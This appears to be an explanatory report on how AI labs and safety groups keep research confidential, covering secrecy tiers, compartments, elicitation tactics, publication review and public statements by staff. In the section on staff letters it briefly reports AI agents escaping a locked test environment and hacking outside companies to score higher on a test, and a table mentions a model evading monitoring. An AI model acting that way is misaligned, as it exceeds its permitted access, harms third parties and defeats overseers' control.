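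A member who wanted to share a secret project with one more person first spoke to the project leader and then told everyone on the list, so that they could object. Leahy settled disputes and could veto a unanimous choice. A project could move from secret to private only if Leahy and every member agreed. A private project could become public only if every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agreed. Conjecture was still choosing those outsiders when it published the policy. A project could also be made more secret, but this was risky because trying to withdraw something public can attract more readers to it.

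Staff and interns signed confidentiality agreements that repeated the policy. Conjecture promised to dismiss anyone who broke it intentionally, executives included. Leahy decided whether a leak was intentional and had to explain the reasoning to everyone who knew the secret. If Leahy was the suspect, the next person in line would judge the case, possibly with outside reviewers. Conjecture treated mistakes differently and wanted to hear about them quickly. It promised not to fire people for raising a concern in good faith, unless the disclosure was particularly egregious.

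Conjecture's policy concentrated a lot of power in its chief executive, Leahy, who knew all the secrets, helped classify them and judged alleged leakers. Conjecture responded that his own reputation was at stake in each decision. This safeguard works only if the other people who know a secret feel free to challenge him.

### What staff should do in conversation

The policy's appendix, which Conjecture offered as advice rather than rules, gives several example conversations. In one, a researcher from another organisation asks a Conjecture employee at a conference what everyone is working on. The appendix advises the employee to describe the public projects and says they may add that the company has private and secret ones, even if they work on none of those. If everybody gives this answer, it reveals nothing about the person giving it.

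In another example, someone at a coffee gathering describes an idea close to the employee's secret project. The employee may listen but can't share anything from the project in return, even if the two may never meet again. Conjecture called the delay in getting permission "a feature and not a bug".

An employee who realises that they have said too much should tell the project leader and Leahy before speaking to the listeners again. Going straight back to ask the listeners to keep quiet could make them remember a remark they had hardly noticed.

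The advice on honesty is harder to follow. Conjecture wanted staff who were asked directly to admit that they were following a secrecy policy and explain why, but it also told them that it was usually safer to avoid implying that a secret existed. Staff can follow both instructions by talking about other work, but only until the listener asks a second time.

### One sentence in three tiers

Suppose a Conjecture engineer wants to tell someone, "We're training with the trick from that Toronto paper." The paper is public and the sentence doesn't explain how the trick works, but it reveals that Conjecture uses the trick, so the policy would presume the sentence to be an infohazard.

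| Tier of the project | Who may hear the sentence | What the engineer must do first |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | People on the project's list | Check the list, or go through the process for adding someone |
| Private | Members of the groups named in the project's access document | Check whether the listener's group already knows, and explain who else does; then tell colleagues about the conversation |
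| Public | Anyone | Use discretion |

If the project is secret, the engineer can't say the sentence to a Conjecture colleague who isn't on the list. If the project is private, they may say it to a friend at Redwood only if the access document names Redwood, and they can't post it on a forum.

The remark "I liked the Toronto paper" is harder to classify. It is an opinion about published work that thousands of people could express, but a listener who knows that the speaker works on making training faster may hear it as a recommendation. Tiers work well for repositories and documents, which can carry a label, but Conjecture admitted that ideas are very hard to track and tried to tie them to projects wherever possible.

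### The costs Conjecture admitted

Conjecture used arithmetic to argue for short lists. If each person independently has a 95% chance of keeping a secret, the chance that 30 people all keep it is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. At 99% each the chance is 74%, and at 90% it is 4%. By the same formula, five people at 95% each would keep the secret 77% of the time. A longer list is still riskier in practice, although these percentages are illustrations and people in one office don't behave independently, because they copy each other's habits.

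Conjecture weighed this against the loss to research. It guessed that 99% of ideas are "brain food" rather than solutions, and are valuable only if people share them. Teams may also repeat each other's work if they don't know about it. The policy asked staff to discuss secret and private projects aloud and avoid writing about them where possible, because messages leave copies and Google Docs keeps deleted text in its version history. But people forget what they hear, and new project members have less to read.

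Conjecture also expected secrecy to take an emotional toll. Most of its staff were young immigrants whose friends were mainly their colleagues, and colleagues talk about work. It thought lonely or stressed people were more likely to reveal secrets, especially if their main project was secret, frightening or long. It considered giving people some open work alongside their secret work, or letting a trusted friend know the outline of a project. Two employees volunteered to listen to anyone who didn't want to confide in management. Conjecture was also inclined not to employ people who found secrecy difficult, which gives an employee who is struggling a reason to hide it.

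Conjecture designed the policy to prevent accidental leaks and relied on its security measures to stop spies. It planned to review the policy every quarter, but published it while it was still new, so the document can't show how often people leaked information by accident.

### MIRI's secrecy by default

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that worked on the theory of safe AI, had adopted a blunter rule four years earlier. In MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018), its executive director, Nate Soares, called its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit. In *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Axios called this the most extreme response it had seen to worries about publishing dangerous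 work. At the time, AI researchers routinely posted their papers online.

Soares worried that some ideas for making AI safe might also help people make it more powerful. Probability theory helped people invent modern machine learning, whereas interval arithmetic tracks the rounding errors in a calculation without making computers any faster. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which of the two a new idea would resemble, so it preferred to wait before sharing it, possibly for a very long time.

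The other main reason for secrecy was that it seemed to help researchers think. Soares reported that people at MIRI had been shying away from ideas they might later regret publishing. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew nothing would be shared outside. This argument doesn't depend on competitors, but it rests on how MIRI's own staff felt, with no comparison of the work they produced.

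Soares expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, get criticism from outsiders and persuade donors that its work deserved funding. It planned to offset some of the damage to recruitment but expected to bear the full effect of most of the other drawbacks.

By the end of 2020 Soares had concluded that the non-public research he was most excited about had "largely failed". In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), he was unsure whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or flaws in the theory, and he did not list secrecy as a possible cause. Nobody can know whether outside critics would have found a flaw sooner, because they couldn't examine the work. Most of MIRI's other research was still secret by default then.

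MIRI had also kept some projects secret from its own staff. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, a researcher who worked there from 2015 to 2017 recalled that staff were not supposed to ask each other what they were working on, because someone on a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. An executive would connect people whose projects overlapped. This is one person's account of a period before the 2018 announcement. Conjecture later let staff say that they had a secret project but nothing more about it, which protects the project almost as well and spares colleagues from wondering why someone has gone quiet.

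### Compartments at the frontier labs

In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company told people about a given "compute multiplier" only if they needed to know. Compute multipliers are Anthropic's name for design improvements that make training more efficient, which has the same effect as owning more chips. Amodei said a few people could leak all of the multipliers and a larger number could leak one. He compared this approach to that of intelligence agencies and resistance cells, and guaranteed that a company of 1,000 people who all knew every secret would have both a leaker and a spy.

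Conjecture's arithmetic can show how compartments reduce the damage from leaks. Suppose a company has 30 people and six secrets, and each person has a 5% chance of leaking everything they know. If everyone knows everything, the chance of at least one leak is 79%, and any leak gives away all six secrets, so the expected loss is 4.7 secrets. If five different people hold each secret, the chance of at least one leak is still 79%, but each leaker gives away only one secret, so the expected loss falls to 1.4. Compartments also shorten the list of suspects after a leak.

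OpenAI staff call the system "tenting". It is known from press reports that rely mainly on the Financial Times and its unnamed sources. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* reports that employees could discuss o1, then codenamed Strawberry, only with colleagues who had access to the project. According to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, only people with clearance could talk about the project in communal office spaces, and some staff found the restrictions almost impossible to work with. SiliconANGLE (2025) also relayed the Financial Times's account that people were at first told either everything or nothing, and that OpenAI later began giving them access to particular projects as needed.

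*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a further Financial Times report that by November 2026 OpenAI was also physically separating parts of its offices with "tented spaces" and turnstiles, and keeping private and public meeting rooms in different areas. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building in Menlo Park that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

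According to Constantin, Anthropic told the Financial Times that it uses strict vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk. It has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles, which involve monitoring its staff. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, counts 33 people Anthropic hired for counterintelligence work by mid-November 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. The company grew quickly over the same period, so the figures don't show how closely it watches each employee.

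Much less is public about Google DeepMind. The best description of Google's practice is in the 2024 indictment of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer charged with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers. Federal prosecutors wrote that Google limited certain sensitive information to employees whose work related to it. They had to show that Google took reasonable measures to protect its secrets, so they had reason to present its controls favourably. The case concerned chips and data-centre software, and it doesn't establish how DeepMind's researchers limit access to their ideas.

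Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, discouraged its roughly 20 employees from mentioning the company on LinkedIn, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blogger lennxa in *This Scientist Left OpenAI Last Year*. Job candidates had to leave their phones in a Faraday cage, a container that blocks signals. CTech, an Israeli business site, reported that the Tel Aviv office had no sign. Leaving an employer off LinkedIn makes staff harder for recruiters and foreign agents to find, but not for former colleagues who already know where they went.

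These measures, including lists of approved listeners, do little if someone records the people who are allowed to talk. In October 2026 police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer pleaded not guilty. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) quotes researchers who argued that AI companies needed tighter control over what employees can access. A locked meeting room might have stopped such a device.

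### What training covers

The labs have published almost nothing about their confidentiality training. The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that companies such as OpenAI give strict counterintelligence training, which includes warnings about honeypots, people who use romance or sex to obtain secrets. Government guidance covers the same topics in more detail, but it is general advice for businesses and universities and is not evidence of what OpenAI or Anthropic teaches.

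The FBI's brochure *Elicitation Techniques* describes how questioners exploit common habits, such as wanting to be polite, to seem well informed and to correct other people's mistakes. Most of the techniques are easy to imagine at an AI conference:

- **Assumed knowledge.** "Now that you've all given up on that method, what are you using?" A researcher who answers the question has confirmed the first half of it.
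- **Bracketing.** "Was the run closer to 10,000 chips or 50,000?" The range invites a more exact number.
- **A deliberate mistake.** "I heard your new model was just the old one with more data." An engineer who spent a year on the new design may find this hard to leave alone.
- **Trading confidences.** The questioner offers a secret, real or invented, and waits for one in return.

A skilled questioner may start with a broad subject, move towards the detail they want and then return to general conversation, so that the important question doesn't stand out afterwards.

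Curious researchers do all of this innocently. Someone who guesses a number at dinner probably just wants to know whether they are right. Training people to spot spies will therefore raise a lot of false alarms, and it will miss the friend at a rival lab who isn't trying to gather information but remembers the answer. Training is more useful when it teaches people which facts are off limits, whoever is asking.

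The FBI brochure suggests that employees deflect questions by pointing to public information, asking "Why do you ask?", giving a vague answer or changing the subject. They can also say that they can't discuss the matter or would have to check with the security office. The brochure also lists claiming not to know, which would often be a lie and would fit poorly with Conjecture's request for honesty about keeping secrets.

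Stock answers fail if staff use them only when there is something to hide. If a researcher says "no" to every false rumour about the next model but "I can't comment" to a true one, a friend will soon learn that "I can't comment" means yes. The refusal works only if staff also use it for false rumours, which is awkward because denying nonsense feels harmless.

Staff also need to know when to report an approach. Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), part of the security service MI5, runs a campaign called *Think Before You Link* about fake profiles on professional networks. When it began in 2021, officials said such profiles had approached at least 10,000 British people in five years. The campaign asks people to recognise a suspicious profile, realise the risk, report it to a security manager and remove the contact. One flattering message about paid consulting looks harmless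 to the person who receives it, but if six people on the same project report one, the security team can see that someone may be targeting the project.

The NPSA's *Trusted Research* guidance tells researchers to think before an overseas conference about what they can share and what their devices contain. The FBI advises business travellers to leave unneeded devices at home, keep the others with them rather than in a hotel safe, and have the company check them afterwards. Device precautions don't protect what researchers remember, so it also helps to decide before the flight which results they are free to discuss.

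### Whether the rules work

Nobody has published a controlled test of confidentiality rules at a frontier lab. The closest evidence comes from studies of other technology companies and from experiments in which researchers tried to get information out of people.

David Hannah, a management researcher, surveyed about a hundred employees at two high-technology companies for *Should I Keep a Secret?* (2005). He distinguished rules that restrict access to trade secrets from rules about how to handle them, such as how to store documents. Employees who were more familiar with the handling rules felt more obliged to protect secrets, while those more familiar with the access restrictions felt less obliged. A plausible explanation is that employees see handling rules as a sign that the company trusts them with something valuable, and access restrictions as a sign of distrust.

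If that holds at AI labs, tents may weaken people's wish to keep quiet even as they reduce what each person can leak. The study is small, though, and measured what people felt at one moment rather than what they disclosed. A company might also impose the tightest restrictions where loyalty is already a problem.

*Why and How Do Employees Break and Bend Confidential Information Protection Rules?* (2015), a qualitative study of high-technology workers by Hannah and Robertson, found that employees tended to break or bend rules that got in the way of their work or of relationships they valued. Bending a rule meant following only part of it, or following what they took to be its purpose. An AI researcher might bend a rule by describing a result to a friend without naming the model. Interviews can't show how common this behaviour is, but they suggest that employees will make their own exceptions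 to a rule that stops them from getting help with their work.

People who try to protect confidential information may still reveal more than they intend. In *The Scharff-Technique* (2014), Simon Oleszkiewicz, Pär Anders Granhag and Sebastian Cancino Montecinos gave 60 volunteers information about a fictional terrorist plot and told them to reveal neither too much nor too little. Some interviewers asked direct questions. Others used the approach of Hanns Scharff, a German interrogator in the Second World War, who was friendly, acted as if he already knew most of the story and let prisoners correct or confirm his claims. Scharff's approach drew out more new information. The volunteers who faced it also underestimated how much they had revealed, while those who faced direct questions overestimated it. A lab that relies on staff to report their own slips will therefore tend to miss those made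 in friendly conversations of this kind.

Warnings alone may do little. For *Priming and Warnings Are Not Effective to Prevent Social Engineering Attacks* (2017), Marianne Junger, Lorena Montoya and Florian-Jan Overink approached 278 people in a Dutch shopping district with a questionnaire. About 79% wrote down their email address and 44% gave part of their bank account number. Warning people first made no detectable difference. The shoppers had no training and were protecting only their own information, so lab staff may well do better.

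The largest test concerns fake emails rather than conversation. Grant Ho, Ariana Mirian and colleagues followed more than 19,500 employees of a Californian health system through ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025). Trained employees had a failure rate only 1.7% lower than untrained ones, and how recently people had taken the mandatory annual course made no significant difference. Those who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fall for a later email, though they may have been more careful to begin with.

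## Conference talks, papers and public posts

The company can read a paper or prepared talk in draft and cut parts of it or stop it altogether. This check is called prepublication review. It isn't possible in conversation, where a researcher has only a second or two to decide how to answer a question.

### What reviewers change

The frontier labs have published little about how their reviews work. The public knows most about Google's, largely because of a dispute in December 2020 over a paper on the risks of large language models. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, co-wrote the paper. In an email published by the newsletter Platformer, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, wrote that the company required two weeks to review a paper and had received this one a day before its deadline. Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. She set conditions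 for agreeing, which Google treated as a resignation. She maintains that Google fired her.

Reuters reported the same month that Google had added a separate check for "sensitive topics", which required authors to consult legal, policy and public relations staff. A senior manager told researchers writing a study of recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone". Their draft had warned that such systems could promote disinformation and political polarisation. The published version instead said they could promote accurate information and diversity of content.

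Reviewers also have to consider patents. In Europe, inventors generally can't patent something they have already made public, while American law gives them a year to apply. In *In re Klopfenstein* (2004), a US appeals court held that a poster displayed for about two and a half days at a cereal chemists' meeting counted as a publication, even without handouts, so the inventors had applied too late to get a patent. A lab that wants a European patent generally needs to file before its researcher presents a poster on the work.

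A careless detail in a paper can attract more attention than the research. In October 2023, Microsoft researchers posted a paper about CodeFusion, a small model for writing code. One table listed OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo at 20 billion parameters (another word for weights). OpenAI had never published the figure, and Microsoft was its closest partner, so many readers took it for a leak. The researchers withdrew the paper and explained that they had copied the number from a Forbes article and had no direct knowledge of it. A reviewer could have prevented the confusion by removing the figure before the paper was posted.

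### Google DeepMind's 2025 rules

DeepMind built its reputation on published research. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the company had placed a six-month embargo on some generative AI papers, one of several changes to its publishing practices. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Other outlets relayed the Financial Times article, so their accounts don't corroborate one another.

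*Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that DeepMind authors had to get several approvals before they could publish. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind blocked some papers entirely.

Researchers also told the Financial Times that DeepMind had held back papers that showed Google's own models performing poorly or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Neither kind of paper would necessarily help a rival build a better model. A report that Gemini fails at some task is mainly useful to customers and outside researchers, so if the account is right, DeepMind was using its review to protect Google's image and its relations with OpenAI as well as its secrets. The Financial Times also quoted a person who said DeepMind did not block papers on security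 flaws and routinely published them after giving the affected company time to fix the flaws.

Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* repeats a current researcher's remark that they could not imagine DeepMind releasing the transformer paper for general use today. According to a summary by the blogger Berkowitz, DeepMind answered that the changes helped researchers by telling them early which work they could publish, and that it still published hundreds of papers a year. Both may be true, because a company can publish hundreds of papers and still withhold the few its competitors most want to read.

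RAND's researchers cited a rate of progress at which the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months. At that rate, the requirement falls by about 40% in six months (1 − 2^(−6/8) ≈ 0.41). By the end of a six-month embargo, the field's average progress would therefore save about as much compute as a method that saved 40% at the start. The embargo takes away most of a rival's benefit from a modest improvement, but a more fundamental result keeps much of its value.

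A six-month embargo can delay a conference presentation by more than six months. Suppose a team finished a paper in early May 2025, in time to submit it to NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. Without an embargo, the team could have presented the work that December. If the embargo blocked submission as well as publication, the team had to wait until November, submit to ICML, another large conference, in January 2026, and present in July, 14 months after finishing the paper. The team could have posted the paper online in November, but another group might have published the same idea by then.

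Nobody outside the company knows whether DeepMind still applies the embargo. According to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*, the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that Google was overhauling DeepMind's research strategy and had reassigned most of the AlphaFold papers' original authors over the previous year. These changes affect what people work on and may leave them with less to publish, whatever the review rules are.

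### OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing, while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. The GPT-4 Technical Report, released in March 2023, left out the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, data and training method. OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons.

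More recent complaints have been about research that contains no training secrets but, like the DeepMind papers on Gemini's weaknesses, might embarrass the company behind it. Wired reported in December 2025 that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left amid concern that the company was reluctant to publish work on the harm AI could do to the economy. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. OpenAI replied that it had hired a chief economist and widened the scope of the research.

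In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic wrote that it generally does not publish work on making models more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up progress in AI. It publishes a lot of its safety research, but leaves out some details. For *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), its researchers extracted up to 34 million features (patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts) from Claude 3 Sonnet. The paper says they studied a layer halfway through the model, but not how many layers or weights the model had. Outsiders could try the method on an open-weight model, but they couldn't repeat the original experiment.

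Meta's main research group, FAIR, had been among the most open in the industry. The Information reported in October 2025 that Meta had begun to require an additional review of FAIR's papers, which upset some staff. At the time, Meta was spending heavily on a separate superintelligence lab, whose leaders had more reason to worry about what competitors might learn from FAIR.

### Questions, posters and recruiting

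Approval of a paper covers its text but not the answers staff give to questions afterwards. Suppose a lab's paper reports that a training method works on models of up to 8 billion weights, and someone at the poster asks whether it works on larger ones. "It held at every size we tried" reveals that the lab ran larger experiments and that they succeeded. "We haven't checked" may be a lie. "The paper goes up to 8 billion" is true and discloses no unpublished results, but it sounds evasive, and if the speaker has talked freely about everything else, the sudden caution suggests there is something to withhold.

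No frontier lab has published rules for answering audience questions at conferences, so the general confidentiality agreement applies. It is probably safest for staff to agree on answers to likely questions with the company's reviewers beforehand, starting with scale, failed variants and whether the company uses the method in its products. Poster sessions are harder to handle than lectures because they can last for hours, the audience keeps changing, and the people with the best follow-up questions are often building a rival system.

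Labs attend conferences largely to recruit. They pay for booths and invite promising researchers to private events, where staff have to make a job appealing without describing the work. They can discuss salary, computing power and talented colleagues more easily than the experiments a new employee would run. Someone choosing between two labs may therefore know more about their offers than about their current research.

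*Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, by a team that included researchers from Alibaba's Qwen group, won a best paper award at NeurIPS 2025. The team compared about 30 variants of the attention mechanism, training models of up to 15 billion weights on as many as 3.5 trillion tokens, and found that one small addition made training more stable and improved performance. The result is short enough to explain beside a poster, but many labs would have kept it secret. The prize committee commended the team for sharing work that required industrial computing resources at a time when the field was becoming less open about language models.

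Submitting a paper also reveals information before it is accepted. ICLR, another leading conference, posts submissions online without the authors' names during review, so a lab can test an idea in public without revealing its interest. In November 2025, a flaw in OpenReview, the website that handles the process, let people look up the names of authors and reviewers for the 2026 conference, so an observer could have learned which company was behind an anonymous paper.

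Nobody has measured how much lab researchers disclose at these events, but academics offer a comparison. *Prepublication Disclosure of Scientific Results* (Thursby, Haeussler and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 7,103 active faculty researchers in nine fields. In seven of the fields, most researchers disclosed results before publication. They did it to get feedback, credit and collaborators. Some, particularly in fields such as mathematics, also wanted to discourage others from working on the same problem.

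Computer scientists were less likely than most researchers to disclose results before publication. About 40% did so, compared with 55% of engineers, according to Physics World's *Most researchers disclose their results before publication*. Across all fields, only about 6% shared early ideas before they were sure the results were valid. Those who shared least were the most worried that other researchers would publish first. Computer science conferences publish papers within months, which may give people in the field less reason to talk about results early.

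Academics also withhold important results from public talks, so a lab researcher who does the same is not breaking with an otherwise open culture. Thursby and colleagues estimated that differences in how academics perceived norms, competition and commercialisation accounted for about 70% of the variation in disclosure between fields. Frontier AI is now extremely competitive and commercial, so if the same pattern holds, its researchers are likely to disclose less than those academics did. But the academics could decide for themselves whether the credit was worth the risk. At a lab, the researcher gets much of the credit for a disclosure while the employer takes most of the risk, so the two will often disagree about when to share.

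### Opinions and facts in public posts

Posts and interviews usually get less review than papers, and many are about the speaker's own views. A confidentiality agreement covers information, so an employee can normally say "I think this is dangerous" without breaking it. But an insider's opinion may rest on information outsiders haven't seen.

| Statement by an employee | What outsiders learn | How a lab would probably treat it |
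|---|---|---|
| "I think this technology is dangerous." | The speaker's view | Opinion |
| "I'm more worried than I was in the spring." | That the speaker's view has changed, perhaps because of something at work | Opinion, though people may guess at the reason |
| "Our next model is what changed my mind." | That a new model exists and at least one employee finds it alarming | Non-public fact |
| "Our next model got round its monitoring in a test." | An unpublished safety result | Non-public fact, even if the law would protect a report of it to the authorities |

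In February 2025 Benjamin De Kraker, an engineer at Elon Musk's xAI, posted a personal ranking of AI models for writing code. He put Grok 3, which xAI had not yet released, below OpenAI's best models and marked it "TBD". De Kraker wrote that xAI then told him to delete the post or lose his job, and he resigned. According to Futurism's *Poster's Paradise*, xAI reportedly objected that the mention of Grok 3 was confidential, although Musk had announced the model on the same platform more than a month before.

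The existence of Grok 3 was public, so that part of xAI's objection looks weak. The ranking is harder to judge, because readers could reasonably assume that an xAI engineer had tried the model or heard from people who had, and they might take third or fourth place as inside information. Windows Central reports that De Kraker insisted the ranking was only his opinion and that he didn't know where Grok 3 would end up. He also suspected that the low placing was what had annoyed the company. The public account of xAI's demand comes from De Kraker. If it is accurate, he could have avoided the dispute by leaving the unreleased model off the list, but xAI could also have ignored a guess that would be out of date within days.

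Sulaiman Ghori, another xAI engineer, disclosed much more in a long podcast interview with Ti Morse in January 2026. Ghori described how the company was developing AI workers that would operate a computer as a person does, and an idea for running them on the computers in parked Teslas. Ghori also said that xAI had built data centres faster by using temporary permits meant for carnivals, and agreed with the host's joke that it was a "carnival company". Wayt and Holmes wrote in *How xAI Plans to Automate White-Collar Workers* that the interview was notable because AI startups rarely talk about the trouble they have building such products or using them internally.

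Ghori left xAI within days of the podcast's release. According to a Business Insider article excerpted in Briefly's *10 quotes about xAI and Elon Musk*, neither Ghori nor the company explained why, and it is unclear whether the interview was related. Even if xAI had approved an interview in advance, it might not have approved every answer. The remark about permits describes a business tactic, embarrasses the company, and might interest a regulator.

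People can decline to answer an interview question while admitting that they are holding something back. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Ilya Sutskever in November 2025 how people learn so efficiently, Sutskever replied that he had many opinions, but that this was one of the machine learning ideas researchers no longer discuss freely. Listeners could have guessed that his company, Safe Superintelligence, probably cares about the question, and his reply did not reveal how the company hopes to answer it.

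### Staff letters on policy

Employees can argue about what governments or companies should do without revealing anything they learned at work. The US Constitution's guarantee of free speech restrains only the government, so it doesn't stop a private employer from punishing them for such arguments. California's Labor Code gives them some protection by forbidding employers to control their employees' political activities or to threaten dismissal over them. The law doesn't excuse anyone who discloses a secret while campaigning.

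The largest example so far is "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on July 28, 2026. Its signatories asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. All 1,134 initial signatories worked at companies building frontier models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Thinking Machines, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The number of signatories had passed 1,200 by July 29, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), and had reached 1,324 by August 2 (Willison, 2026).

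The signatories could make their case from public events without revealing anything confidential, even if they worked at OpenAI. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said the incident had led OpenAI to pause its model training, and that society might need time to adapt to some new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

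So many signatures from insiders may indicate that people who see unreleased models take the prospect of very fast progress seriously, but outsiders can't tell from the signatures which results persuaded the signers.

The letter is a weak test of whether employees are free to disagree with their bosses, because many of the bosses agreed with it. Dario Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI also published a supportive statement, saying that the world might at some point need to pace AI progress (reproduced by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). By contrast, the OpenAI staff who signed "A Right to Warn" in 2024 criticised their employer's own agreements, and those still at the company withheld their names.

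Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees came closer to a conflict with management earlier in 2026, when they signed an open letter urging their companies to resist Pentagon pressure to loosen restrictions on the use of their models. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company would not let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement Anthropic had rejected, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The employees could give their opinions on a public dispute, but anyone who added the terms their own company was discussing would have disclosed non-public information.

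Former employees can speak more bluntly. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026 over safety concerns. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes him speaking at a protest outside the company's San Francisco headquarters on November 19, the day its shares began trading. More than 100 protesters demanded a ban on using AI systems to build more powerful ones autonomously. Coxon no longer had a job there to lose, but confidentiality duties normally outlast employment, so the difference between sharing his views and revealing confidential information still mattered.

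### Before a share offering

American companies have another reason to control public statements when they are about to sell shares to the public. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company generally may not offer shares before it files a registration statement describing its business and risks. The SEC interprets "offer" broadly enough to include publicity that could stir up demand. After the filing, the company can usually make written offers only through its prospectus until the SEC allows the sale. Lawyers call this time the quiet period. If a company breaks the rules, the SEC can delay the offering, and buyers may be able to get their money back.

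Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, and gave almost no other information. It had not set the number of shares or the price, and it said it was publishing the announcement under Rule 135, which limits such notices to a few basic facts. Journalists, and analysts at firms outside the deal, could still speculate about its value, as *The IPO Quiet Period Explained*, on the personal finance blog Financial Samurai, points out.

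The rules are aimed at the company and people acting on its behalf, so a researcher's personal post is not automatically an offer of shares. It could become a problem if it promoted the shares or if the company had encouraged it. Internal messages also carry some risk because they can leak. In 2011, while Groupon was preparing to go public, someone leaked a long email to staff in which its chief executive, Andrew Mason, defended the business, and Groupon ended up reprinting it in its prospectus. Companies therefore commonly tell everyone to avoid discussing the offering, revenue or forecasts. Anthropic's instructions to its own staff are not public.

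The quiet period did not stop Anthropic's people from speaking about AI policy. The month after the company announced its draft filing, Amodei signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter to the government requesting tools to slow AI down. Such a letter does not promote anyone's shares, and its message was close to what Anthropic would later tell investors. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the public filing of October 26 also warned that the company's stance on safety could bring "political backlash". An employee who calls AI dangerous can therefore cite a document that the company gave to investors.

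Once a company's shares are trading, a remark such as "The next model has slipped to March" might move the share price. If an employee tells a friend this so that the friend can trade on it, both could be liable for insider trading. This rule has long applied to staff at Google and Meta, and has applied to Anthropic staff for their own company's shares since November 2026.

Before the listing, Anthropic considered requiring all employees to sell their shares through preset trading plans, according to The Standard's summary of a report by The Information, *Anthropic mulls mandatory employee stock trading plans after IPO The Information reports*. These plans fix the timing, amount and price of sales in advance, which makes it harder to accuse employees of trading on something they learned later. Companies usually reserve them for top executives and some finance and legal staff. When the report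 came out in July, it was unclear whether Anthropic had decided.

Anthropic wanted to keep information flowing freely among its employees after the listing, a person familiar with the discussions said, according to *Anthropic被曝9月上市，还要限制员工出售股票* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same report. Amodei gives staff two long talks a month on his thinking and sometimes shares his views on the company's internal Slack. If thousands of people hear such things and can sell shares whenever they like, the company has to worry about each sale. Preset plans would let it keep talking openly to staff, but employees would lose the freedom to choose when to sell. The plans would not stop an employee from telling someone outside the company what Amodei said.

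## Dinners, group chats and shared houses

Researchers at dinner or in a group chat rely on habits they share with their friends. Almost everything known about these habits comes from personal accounts, few of them by lab employees. Many of the accounts come from LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people who worry about AI risk, including some lab employees.

### What friends at other labs pass on

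Buck, the safety researcher who hears gossip about one AI company from friends at another, adds that some companies are good at tracking rumours about their competitors. Lab employees also tell Buck things that are not widely known but are not important commercial secrets.

Researchers also talk to each other about AI companies when considering job offers. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Law in Action, reported that researchers who met Mark Zuckerberg at his homes to discuss joining Meta were privately comparing gossip and calculating Meta's chances of winning the AI race.

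Anecdotes like these show that information crosses between companies, but not how much crosses or whether the first person to pass it on broke a rule. They also make gossip look more reliable than it is, because people tend to remember the rumours that came true. In early 2025 the chip industry analyst Dylan Patel repeated a San Francisco rumour that Anthropic had a better model than OpenAI's o3 and wouldn't release it because its written reasoning was scary (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA, xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters*). Weeks later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which let users read its reasoning. If that was the model people meant, they were right that it existed but wrong that Anthropic wouldn't release it.

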